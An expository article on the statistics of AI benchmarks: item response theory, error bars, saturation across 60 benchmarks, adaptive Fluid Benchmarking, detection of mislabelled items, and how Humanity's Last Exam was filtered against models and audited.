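# How tests near the limit of AI models' abilities separate stronger systems from weaker ones

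## What a test needs in order to tell strong systems apart

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give to AI systems to compare them. Researchers mark each response right or wrong using an answer key or an automatic check, such as a program that runs the system's code. The score is usually the percentage of items the system gets right, so 350 out of 500 is a score of 70%.

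A test can separate systems only within a limited range of ability. It has a ceiling, where nearly every system passes, and a floor, where nearly every system fails. Two systems at the ceiling can get the same score even if their abilities differ a good deal, just as a spelling test for ten-year-olds cannot separate a good copy editor from a great one. Language models have improved so fast that many benchmarks no longer separate them well, a problem researchers call saturation.

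Telling systems apart matters because people act on the differences. A firm choosing between two models wants to know whether the more expensive one is better or only scored higher by chance. Researchers need to know whether a flattening curve means that models have stopped improving or that the test has run out of hard items. Some developers have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of skill, and they rely partly on tests to show that it has not reached that level. Those tests must include items the model fails, because a test on which it passes nearly everything puts a lower limit on its ability but no useful upper limit. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes the benchmark score as a governance instrument, since press releases and regulatory filings both rely on it.

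### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Examiners of human beings met this problem long before anyone tested a language model. The statistics they built for it, item response theory (IRT), carry over with the models as the test-takers. From a table of which system got which item right, IRT estimates three things together: each system's ability, written θ; each item's difficulty, written b; and each item's discrimination, written a, which is how sharply the chance of solving the item rises with ability. The two-parameter model (two parameters per item) puts the chance p that a system solves an item at

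p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a system solves it half the time. If an item has a = 1.5, a system one unit above its difficulty solves it 82% of the time, and a system one unit below solves it 18% of the time. With a = 0.5, the same two systems solve it 62% and 38% of the time, so a right answer is much weaker evidence about which of them produced it. The scale is usually set so that the average test-taker is near 0 and most others fall between −3 and +3.

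How much can one answer reveal about ability? Nudge the ability up a little and p rises at the rate a·p(1−p), which is the signal. A single right-or-wrong answer also scatters around p with variance p(1−p), which is the noise. Square the signal, divide by the noise, and the result is the item's information:

information = a²p(1−p)

An item's information peaks at a²/4, where p is one half, and falls on both sides. The information in a whole test is the sum over its items (Partchev, 2004, *A visual guide to item response theory*), and the standard error of the ability estimate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is one over the square root of that sum. An item that is far too easy or far too hard for a system adds almost nothing. A system that gets every item right has no finite ability estimate, because a higher ability would always explain the perfect score slightly better. A system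 that scores zero has no finite estimate either, because a lower ability would always explain that score slightly better.

So the useful items change as systems improve. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models, then simulated a training run on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Very easy items gave the most information at the start of the run, and very difficult items gave the most at the end.

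### Standard errors and a worked example

A test score is an estimate with some error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's items as a random draw from a much larger pool, so a different draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much scores vary between draws. For items marked right or wrong, it is √(s(1−s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of items. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If the test were repeated with many new draws, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

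Now suppose that one system has ability 2.0 and another 2.5, and that every item has a = 1.5. Write p₁ and p₂ for their chances of solving an item, q for 1 − p, and Δ for the gap between their expected scores. The gap reaches 1.96 standard errors when

n ≈ 1.96²(p₁q₁ + p₂q₂) / Δ²

With items of difficulty 2.25, midway between the two systems' abilities, p₁ is 0.407 and p₂ is 0.593. Each pq is 0.241 and Δ is 0.185, so n is about 3.84 × 0.483 / 0.0343, or 54. The same calculation gives a very different n for much easier or much harder items.

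| Item difficulty (b) | Score at ability 2.0 | Score at ability 2.5 | Gap in points | Information per item at ability 2.25 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.07 | about 435 |
| 2.25 | 41% | 59% | 18.5 | 0.56 | about 54 |
| 5 | 1% | 2% | 1.2 | 0.04 | about 890 |

Every row compares the same two systems, with the same difference in ability, and only the items change. Telling the systems apart takes about eight times as many easy items as well-placed ones, and about sixteen times as many very hard items. On a test of 200 easy items, the systems would score 95% and 98%, and a careful reader could not tell from those scores which was better. Making a test harder helps only until its items become too hard for both systems. A test on which both score 1 or 2% is even worse at separating them than one on which both score in the high nineties.

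An item's discrimination, *a*, matters just as much as its difficulty. Halving *a* from 1.5 to 0.75 while keeping the difficulty at 2.25 raises the number of items needed from 54 to about 218, roughly four times as many, because the formula for an item's information includes a factor of *a*².

These counts are minimums. They make the expected gap equal to the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, so chance pushes the observed gap below the threshold about half the time. Miller's sample-size formula adds a margin for this, and detecting the gap in 80% of attempts takes about twice as many items, roughly 890, 110 and 1,820 respectively. Overlapping confidence intervals are also a poor test of whether two systems differ. At 54 items, each system's 95% interval extends about 13 points either way, so the intervals overlap (28 to 54% and 46 to 72%) even though the expected gap reaches the threshold.

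### Where the model is too simple

Real items are much less uniform. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark, which means the most information an item could contribute varied about a hundredfold. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that on three of its benchmarks, AIR-Bench 2024, SafetyBench and WMDP-Bio, a small number of highly discriminating items carried most of the information, while the vast majority carried little. The number of items in a benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to how well it separates systems.

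Hard items also don't always discriminate well. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) ranked the subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with dozens of subjects, by average discrimination. High school government and politics ranked first, while college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics ranked last, though they were relatively difficult. Difficulty estimates also become unstable when discrimination is close to zero, so the exact positions are not very reliable. Low discrimination can also indicate a faulty item. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of their low-discrimination items had wrong answer keys.

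The model also assumes that one number can order the systems. The system with the higher θ therefore has the higher predicted chance of success on every item (*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, 2026). This assumption fails when one strong system is better at proofs and another is better at debugging. LSIRM adds a term for how well a particular system suits a particular item, but this requires estimating many more quantities.

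It is hard to estimate how well a benchmark's items discriminate between language models, because there are few test-takers. A benchmark has perhaps one or two hundred models, only a handful of them near the frontier, while an exam board has thousands of candidates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items, and checked those items on the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Pulling the estimates towards typical values raised that to 68%, so the items still lost about a third.

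Researchers disagree about how far to trust such fits. Hofmann and colleagues chose MMLU items to suit each system's estimated ability. Their results were steadier and more predictive than those from random selection, with a fiftieth of the items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, is more sceptical and cites two earlier studies in which IRT worked poorly. Wang's explanation is that a language model's answer to a single item is often too erratic for a few answers to show whether the item is at fault. IRT is probably safest for explaining why some tests separate systems better than others. Its estimates for individual items deserve more suspicion, especially at the top of the scale, where there is the least data.

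### Comparing systems item by item

Two systems usually take the same test, so they can be compared item by item, which is more precise than comparing their averages. For example, system A might solve 50 of 100 items and system B 58. Treated as two separate scores, the 8-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points and is weak evidence that B is better. But if both systems solved 49 of the items and neither solved 41, they disagreed on only 10, and B solved 9 of those. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time. The standard error of the average item-by-item difference is about 3 points, which makes the 8-point gap 2.6 standard errors.

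Testing both systems on the same items largely removes the effect of chance in which items were chosen. An unusually easy set raises both scores and leaves the difference between them much the same. The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), where A and B are the two scores. The covariance is larger the more the systems succeed and fail on the same items, as similar language models mostly do. Miller calls this gain "free", since it requires no extra items or runs, only access to the item-level results.

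Pairing does not always reduce the count. In the worked example, every item is equally difficult, so no differences in difficulty make the systems' scores vary together. The covariance is therefore zero, and the count stays at 54.

Wang quantifies the gain for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that solve about half of them, scores must differ by about 11 points to reach conventional significance in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces the required difference to 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each problem as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

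Error bars, when published, are often too narrow. One reason is that items come in families of related questions. MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, has 2,500 items but only 250 distinct problems, each in several languages. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. Miller found that allowing for this nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM and tripled it on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Solomon Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. The software library *evalci* (2026) can correct this by computing paired and family-adjusted intervals from benchmark results, and all its methods are decades old.

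### The choice of items and the luck of the run

Averaging over repeated answers helps because a score has two sources of variation, whose variances add up to the total. One is the choice of items, since another equally good set would have been a little easier or harder for this system. The other is variation between runs. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same system can solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next.

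Repeating a test reduces only the variation between runs. Miller gives an example in which a system's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. The choice of items then contributes a variance of 1/12 per item, and variation between runs contributes 1/6. Running every item twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running every item four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, so the examiner needs more items to reduce it further.

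The variation that an error bar should include depends on the claim being made. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of work published by the US standards agency in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the items in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar items. An error bar for the benchmark itself only needs to include variation between runs. An error bar for the wider universe must also include variation from the choice of items, which makes it wider. Among 22 frontier models that NIST analysed, some pairs differed significantly on the items of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but not on the wider universe of similar items. A significant difference on a benchmark's items therefore doesn't establish a difference in the skill that people take the benchmark to measure.

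Miller advises against reducing the randomness by lowering a model's temperature, a setting that at zero should make the model always choose the most likely next word. In the evenly spread case above, with simple true-or-false items, zero temperature turns every chance above one half into a certain pass and every chance below it into a certain failure. The total variance stays at 1/4, but all of it now comes from the choice of items, so repeated runs cannot reduce it.

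Setting the temperature to zero does not make runs agree. *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of AI agents that build websites, included the same coding model twice under conditions that were identical for the first attempt. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between pass and fail. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents 60,000 times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. They conclude that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be only noise. The gaps between neighbours at the top of a leaderboard are often no bigger than that.

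### The most informative items also vary most

The quantity p(1−p) appears in both the information an item gives and the variance of a single answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an item's information as the variability of the response, weighted by the square of the discrimination. If p is a system's chance of success on each fresh attempt, the items it solves about half the time are the best for measuring it and also the most likely to give a different result on another attempt.

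A score that varies little between runs can still be a poor measure of ability. Suppose a test has 50 items with a = 1.5. If a system has a 50% chance of solving each item, its score will have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between runs. If it has a 95% chance, the standard deviation will be only about 3 points, which makes the test look more than twice as reliable. But near the ceiling, the score also changes much less with ability, so the ability estimate is less precise. Its standard error is 0.43 at 95%, compared with 0.19 at 50%.

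Noise on well-placed items is therefore acceptable if the test makes up for it with more items or more runs. Designers of hard tests are tempted to use fewer, because difficult tasks are expensive to write and slow to run, and some tests of AI agents have fewer than 100. Wang considers the defence that success on a truly hard problem cannot be luck. This is fair for a single famous open problem, where one solution would convince anybody. But systems are expected to fail such a problem, and that failure reveals almost nothing. Once systems solve some of the items some of the time, sample size matters again. Each item on a small, hard test takes hours of work and yields only a pass or a fail. Wang suggests getting more information from each attempt by looking at how the system reached its answer, as a human interviewer does with a candidate.

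## Sixty benchmarks and how much separating power they have left

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that nearly half of 60 widely used language benchmarks no longer separate the leading models well. Their ranking of the benchmarks by how well they still separate these models holds up when the settings of their formula change, but the figure of nearly half is much less reliable.

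### Choosing the benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 model cards and technical reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and added others from a search for highly cited papers. They then dropped benchmarks that had unclear scoring, included images, or lacked a reasonably current leaderboard (a public table of scores). Finally, they added more of the scarce kinds, such as multilingual tests. The 60 are therefore a sample of popular text benchmarks, and the results may not carry over to obscure or specialised ones.

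A team of 23 researchers then recorded the properties of each benchmark, including its age, its size, the top five scores, who wrote the items and whether the test data are public. A second person reviewed every entry. The benchmarks ranged in age from a month to nine and a half years, and in size from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand.

The study distinguishes saturation from stagnation. In both, the top systems' scores are too close to tell apart statistically, but in saturation they are also near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. A stagnant benchmark may start to separate systems again when a better kind of model arrives. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in their slides on *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the first version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI as an example.

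### The saturation index

The index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap. If the five systems have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to its standard error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call a value below 0.01 very low, 0.01 to 0.3 low, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.7 to 0.9 high, and 0.9 or above very high. The 0.7 threshold for "high" corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors.

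The formula does not account for how close scores are to the maximum. If the top five systems score between 29% and 30% on a 400-item test, the index is above 0.99, even though every system fails most of the test. The study's count of saturated benchmarks can therefore include stagnant ones, and the study acknowledges that the two are hard to distinguish in practice.

A more serious difficulty is the number of items that goes into the standard error. The authors use the square root of the real number, so a test of 400 items counts as 20. Their reason is that a few enormous benchmarks would otherwise have tiny standard errors and come out as barely saturated whatever their scores. They also tried the full number, and tried ignoring size altogether, which amounts to counting every test as a single item. With a best score of 94% and a fifth-best of 90% on 400 items, the three choices give very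 different answers:

| Items counted | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.3 points | 0.10 | 0.99 | very high |
| 20 (the default) | 8.6 points | 0.47 | 0.80 | high |
| 400 | 1.9 points | 2.09 | 0.01 | low |

If the 400 items are independent, the ordinary calculation in the last row applies, and the gap between first and fifth is just large enough to reach conventional statistical significance. Many items are related, so it is reasonable to widen the error somewhat. But Miller's corrections for this doubled or tripled the error, while using the square root of the item count multiplies it by 4.5 for 400 items and by about 11 for the 14,042 items of MMLU. The default is useful for putting tests of very different sizes on one chart, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular test can separate two particular systems.

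A sensitivity check by Akhtar and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When the index uses the full item count instead of the default, the rank correlation across the 60 benchmarks is 0.92, but only 11 (18.3%) keep their label. When it ignores size, the correlation is 0.88 and 23.3% keep their label. Even comparing first place with third instead of fifth changes about half the labels. Akhtar and colleagues note that most benchmarks move only to a neighbouring label, though the one in the table jumps from high to low. The index can support a claim that one benchmark is more worn out than another, but the number of worn-out benchmarks depends on the choice of exponent.

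### Age, size and the usual safeguards

At the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks have a high or very high index, 14 of them very high. The share is 42.9% among benchmarks released in the past two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend is too weak to be significant by itself. In a regression that included all the properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors.

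Part of the size effect arises because the index's formula includes the number of items. If the scores stay at 94% and 90%, the default index is 0.90 for 100 items, 0.80 for 400 and 0.34 for 10,000. Larger tests do measure more finely, so the advice to build them is sound, but the regression is weak evidence for it.

The study found no detectable benefit from keeping test items private, and the slides go further by listing private test sets under "myth busting". But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit. If two of those four were saturated, a 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. Keeping items private is also meant to stop models from memorising the answers, and a test can do that and still become too easy.

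The evidence on answer format is better because the 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, and the 31 with open-ended answers were of similar age. Their saturation did not differ meaningfully. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. The authors credit only this design choice with some protection, but the groups differ so much in age that it is hard to be sure.

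### Which items do the separating

Even when systems' total scores on a benchmark have become close, some of its items may still separate them. Finding those items requires knowing which system solved which item, but most evaluations publish only the totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for routinely publishing the individual results and introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items.

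The paper uses the archive to compare MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a later version with more answer options and reviewed items. It measures an item's discrimination as the correlation between success on that item and the score on all the others. A negative value means that models that do well on the other items tend to get this one wrong. MMLU-Pro had a smaller share of weakly discriminating items, as its designers intended. But many of its items were very easy for the 72 recent models in the sample, and some discriminated poorly despite the expert review.

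Negative discrimination often means that the answer key is wrong, since a better model is then more likely to give the correct answer and be marked wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used this pattern to detect mislabelled items. They fitted two curves to each item, using the responses of 114 models to seven benchmarks. In one curve, the chance of agreeing with the key approaches 100% as ability rises, and in the other it approaches zero. They flagged the item if the second curve fitted better. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. For instance, one benchmark's preferred answer about Japanese business etiquette included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

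A simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, did almost as well, with 91.5% precision on the top 200. Both figures depend on verdicts from GPT-5.4, a language model that weighed the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share an error, both the detection method and the verdicts used to check it will be wrong. Strong models can also choose a tempting wrong option that weaker ones pick only by chance, which gives a good item a negative slope. A flag is therefore a reason for a person to review the item before anyone deletes it.

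Items can also separate models on something other than the intended skill. One bAbI task tests simple deduction with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. When the OpenEval researchers grouped its items by which models solved them, all 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all the "wolf" items fell into another. Some of the difference between models apparently came from a tendency to answer with certain animals.

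Such preferences can change leaderboard rankings. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* examined 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and estimated how far each model's score depended on a leaning towards particular answers, such as "Yes" or "A". Two models that differed by only 14 correct answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions when the estimated leaning was removed from their scores. Having so many models with similar scores exaggerates these shifts, since a small change in score moves a model past many others.

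If item-level data is released, the items can end up in training data. The OpenEval paper suggests holding some items back, restricting access or delaying publication, and points out that open records also help outsiders detect contamination. The risk is still some reason for caution with a small private test of frontier models, because an expert may need days to replace a leaked item.

### Fluid Benchmarking, step by step

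Once researchers have estimates of each item's difficulty and discrimination, they can stop giving every system the same test. Fluid Benchmarking, the method that Hofmann and colleagues built on their fit to 102 models, works like the adaptive exams in which a candidate who answers well gets harder questions:

1. Fit the item response model to existing results, separately for each benchmark, and hold the item values fixed from then on.
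2. Give the new system a first item, which is the same for every system.
3. Estimate the system's ability from its answers so far, combined with a prior expectation that keeps the estimate finite even if every answer is right.
4. Calculate how much information each unused item would give at that ability, and ask the most informative one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the test reaches a set length or the ability estimate is precise enough.

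Suppose the first item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5, and the prior for ability is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A right answer raises the ability estimate from 0 to about 0.49. Three items remain. One has difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5, and would give 0.49 units of information. Another has difficulty −1 and the same discrimination, and would give 0.20. The third has difficulty 0.5, almost exactly the estimated ability, but a discrimination of only 0.5, and would give 0.06. The method selects the item with difficulty 1 because it would give the most information. If the system had got the first item wrong, its estimate would have dropped to −0.49 and the item with difficulty −1 would have come next.

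Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks with six models, each at 61 to 94 checkpoints in its training. They compared it with randomly chosen items scored either as a percentage or as an IRT ability, which separates the effect of the scoring from the effect of the choice of items. In the table, rank error is how far a model's predicted rank was from its rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. Variation is how much the score fluctuated between training steps, relative to its overall change. Lower is better for both.

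| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Variation, 10 items | Variation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage score | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 10 items, Fluid Benchmarking halves the rank error. With 500, IRT scoring of random items predicts rank almost as well, and choosing the items mostly makes the score steadier. This helps explain why some earlier attempts to apply IRT to language models gave disappointing results. TinyBenchmarks, which gives every model the same 100 items, had a variation of 30.5, worse than the 19.8 for 100 random items and the 6.1 for Fluid Benchmarking.

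The method also selects fewer mislabelled items. A random 100-item selection from MMLU contained 0.75 known labelling errors on average, while an adaptive one contained 0.01. The method can also keep a benchmark useful for longer. In the last 30% of one model's training, its percentage score on 500 HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, while its estimated ability kept rising. The model was still improving on the hard items, but the hundreds of easy items in the percentage score obscured this.

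The length of the test can vary too. Hofmann and colleagues stopped one test when the standard error of the ability estimate fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

How much adaptive choice helps depends on the purpose. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used it to predict models' full scores on eight safety benchmarks. With ten items, the error on three of the benchmarks was 18 to 34% lower than with random choice. With 50 items, random choice did as well or better on five. The most informative items are an unrepresentative sample, which matters if the goal is to reproduce the whole benchmark's score. Adaptive choice can also make small gaps between two systems harder to detect, because systems that answer different items can't be compared item by item.

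The models in the Fluid Benchmarking experiments were also small by current standards, at 65 billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers tested them during training, when ability changes a lot. The experiments did not cover the harder task of separating two finished frontier models.

### Too few models for the statistics

All of this relies on the item estimates, which are shaky because there are too few models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a traditional minimum of 200 for a stable two-parameter fit. OpenEval has between 11 and 252 models per dataset. Many of the models are also closely related. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 192 models, 36 of them from one developer, Alibaba. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had very similar patterns of right and wrong answers, a precaution other studies could copy.

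Discrimination suffers most. If the seven weakest of 15 models fail an item and the eight strongest pass it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of discrimination grows without limit, even if the perfect split was partly luck. A researcher who then picks the items with the highest estimates is picking those that luck helped most. This explains the losses in the split-half check by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. When they pulled the estimates towards typical values, the share of discrimination that survived on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, doubled from 38% to 76%.

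That remedy does not always work with a very small sample. The instruction-following study tried a similar correction with 15 models, and the fit still failed to converge. Its ability estimates ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and its difficulty estimates from −31.9 to 25.2, far outside the usual range. A simpler statistical model, which gives every item the same discrimination, did converge and ranked the 15 AI models in the same order as their scores. That is probably the most one can expect with so few models, though it doesn't show which items separate them best.

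Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the problem so far in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took realistic item values and abilities from six benchmarks, generated artificial results from them, and checked whether four estimation methods could recover the original values. Over 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods were sometimes too slow or computationally demanding to run on large benchmarks. The methods that could run on them gave unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities were unevenly spread.

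One of the four methods is a neural network that Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Lost in Benchmarks?* They applied it to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found that the hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3.0. On the two-parameter curve, with a discrimination of 1.5, a system two units above an item's difficulty solves it 95% of the time. By this estimate, even the hardest items in common use are much too easy for the best systems.

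But the fit used only 12 models, eight strong and four deliberately weak, the kind of small, lopsided group that Jiang and colleagues warn about. It also estimated four values for each item from 12 right-or-wrong answers. One of these values is the highest success rate that any system, however able, could reach. If strong models fail an item, the fit can assign it either a very high difficulty or a moderate difficulty with a low maximum success rate. The second option would make the hardest items look easier than they are. Zhou and colleagues report that their method ranked the 12 models identically on two halves of the test data. But most of the older methods they tried swapped only one pair out of 66, so ranking models this far apart is fairly easy.

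*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) also used 12 models, but its results are more reassuring. It refitted the items 12 times, leaving out a different model each time, and the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark. This is a gentle test, because each refit uses 11 of the original 12 models and difficulty is easier to estimate than discrimination. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) ran a harder test by comparing fits from different groups of models, with 18 models available for each. It checked whether the fits agreed about which items resemble each other, and the correlation ranged from 0.92 on one benchmark to 0.30 on another.

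More data per model would help. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* proposes using the probability a model gives to the correct answer as well as whether its answer was right. This distinguishes a model that was 90% sure of the correct answer from one that was 51% sure. The method assumes that both kinds of response follow the same underlying curve, and it needs access to the probabilities, which some commercial systems do not reveal. Pooling results in archives such as OpenEval addresses the shortage of models directly. In a pool of 122 models, the simple measures of difficulty and discrimination for MMLU-Pro stayed fairly stable when the researchers left out one developer's models at a time.

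Neither remedy helps much with the items that matter most at the frontier. The method assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that no model in the original fit solved. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that a new model stronger than all the original models would quickly reach these items, and that the method could not then rank them by difficulty. They recommend refitting regularly as new results come in, but this means the hardest items can be ranked only after the first models able to solve them appear.

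## Humanity's Last Exam: questions kept because models failed them

One way to find questions that leading models cannot answer is to try each question on those models and keep the ones they fail. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) this way after the best models had scored above 90% on MMLU. HLE is a widely used benchmark of 2,500 academic questions. *Nature* published a paper on it, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in January 2026, a year after the exam's release.

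### How the exam was built

Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. Most of the writers were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper for anyone whose question was accepted. Each question needed a short, checkable answer that a quick web search would not turn up. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest require an exact answer. Mathematics makes up 41% of the set, and around 14% include an image.

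A question had to pass four stages:

1. The submission platform tried it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the question had no image, o1-mini and o1-preview tried it too.
2. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward with one model right, to allow for a lucky guess. Out of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions got through.
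3. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field scored each question and helped its author improve it, which left about 6,000 candidates.
4. The organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. They published 2,500 questions and kept others private, to check whether models had merely memorised the public ones.

One published question is how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail. Hummingbirds have a pair of these bones, each embedded in the sheet of tendon that anchors a tail muscle, much as the human kneecap sits within a tendon. Someone who has dissected a hummingbird or read the right anatomy paper might answer at once, but reasoning alone is unlikely to help. Many of the mathematics questions are hard because they need a long derivation, though they require little obscure knowledge.

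### The handicap for models in the filter

Keeping only the questions that certain models failed lowers those models' scores relative to other models' scores. Suppose two models each have an even chance of solving each question in 20% of the submitted pool and no chance on the rest, and that the two sets of questions are unrelated. Both would score 10% on the whole pool. If only the first model is used as the filter, it solves half of the questions within its ability, and those are removed. It then scores 5.6% on the remaining questions, while the second model still scores 10% and looks nearly twice as good. Real models tend to succeed on the same questions, so the actual gap would be smaller.

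The first model still scores above zero because it failed some questions in the filter by bad luck. The organisers explain the non-zero scores in their own results this way, and they warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

At launch, the four main filter models scored 2.7% (GPT-4o), 4.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 4.6% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 8.0% (o1). The original preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), also lists models from outside the filter, including DeepSeek-R1 at 8.5% and o3-mini at 13.4%, both on the text-only questions. The results don't show that DeepSeek-R1 was better than o1, because the half-point gap is well within the margin of error and o1 was handicapped by its role in the filter. The size of that handicap is hard to judge from these scores, because o3-mini was a newer model and may have been better, and Grok 2, also outside the filter, scored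 only 3.0%.

The handicap also exaggerates progress over time. GPT-5 later scored 25.3%, but the jump from o1's 8.0% starts from an artificially low point.

By late 2026 the filter models were long out of date, so the direct effect of the filtering no longer mattered for ranking the leading models. Their successors might still be affected if models from one company tend to share weaknesses. Four of the six models that filtered the text questions came from OpenAI, so its later models would be the most affected. This is conjecture, and the published scores are not enough to distinguish such an effect from an ordinary difference in ability.

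### How wrong answer keys get through

A question with a wrong answer key almost always passes this kind of filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key, and the models fail all of those but only 20% of the 950 sound ones. The filter then keeps all 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, which raises the faulty share from 5% to about 21%.

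In general, if f is the faulty share of submissions and s is the share of sound questions that the models fail, then

faulty share of survivors = f / (f + s(1 − f))

Better models raise the share of faulty questions among the survivors, because they fail fewer of the sound ones. If they failed only 10% of the sound questions, 34% of the surviving questions would be faulty, and at 5% just over half would be. Careful reviewing can lower that share. In the original example, reviewers who caught half of the faulty survivors and rejected nothing else would reduce it from 21% to 12%.

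About 19% of attempts to write a question for HLE produced one that the models failed. If the models failed every question with a wrong answer key, wrong keys in just 3% of attempts would have been enough to give 15% of the questions that passed this filter a wrong key. A careless contributor also gets the same encouragement as a brilliant one, since both learn only that the models disagree with their answer.

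The questions then went through several stages of review, but many were so specialised that the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify the full solution, only to judge whether the question met the guidelines. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading* reports that the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. After release, the organisers offered rewards for reports of errors.

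### Audits of the answers

Before release, the organisers recruited students from leading US universities to audit 200 questions by solving them in full. They removed or revised questions with problems like those the students found, then repeated the audit on a new sample of 200. They estimate that experts disagree with the answer on 15.4% of the public questions. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about 5 points either way.

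In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, concluded that the published literature contradicted about 29% of the exam's biology and chemistry answers or showed them to be misleading. It used human reviewers and AI-backed analysis to reach this figure. It also released a smaller, vetted set of questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold, or HLE-Gold.

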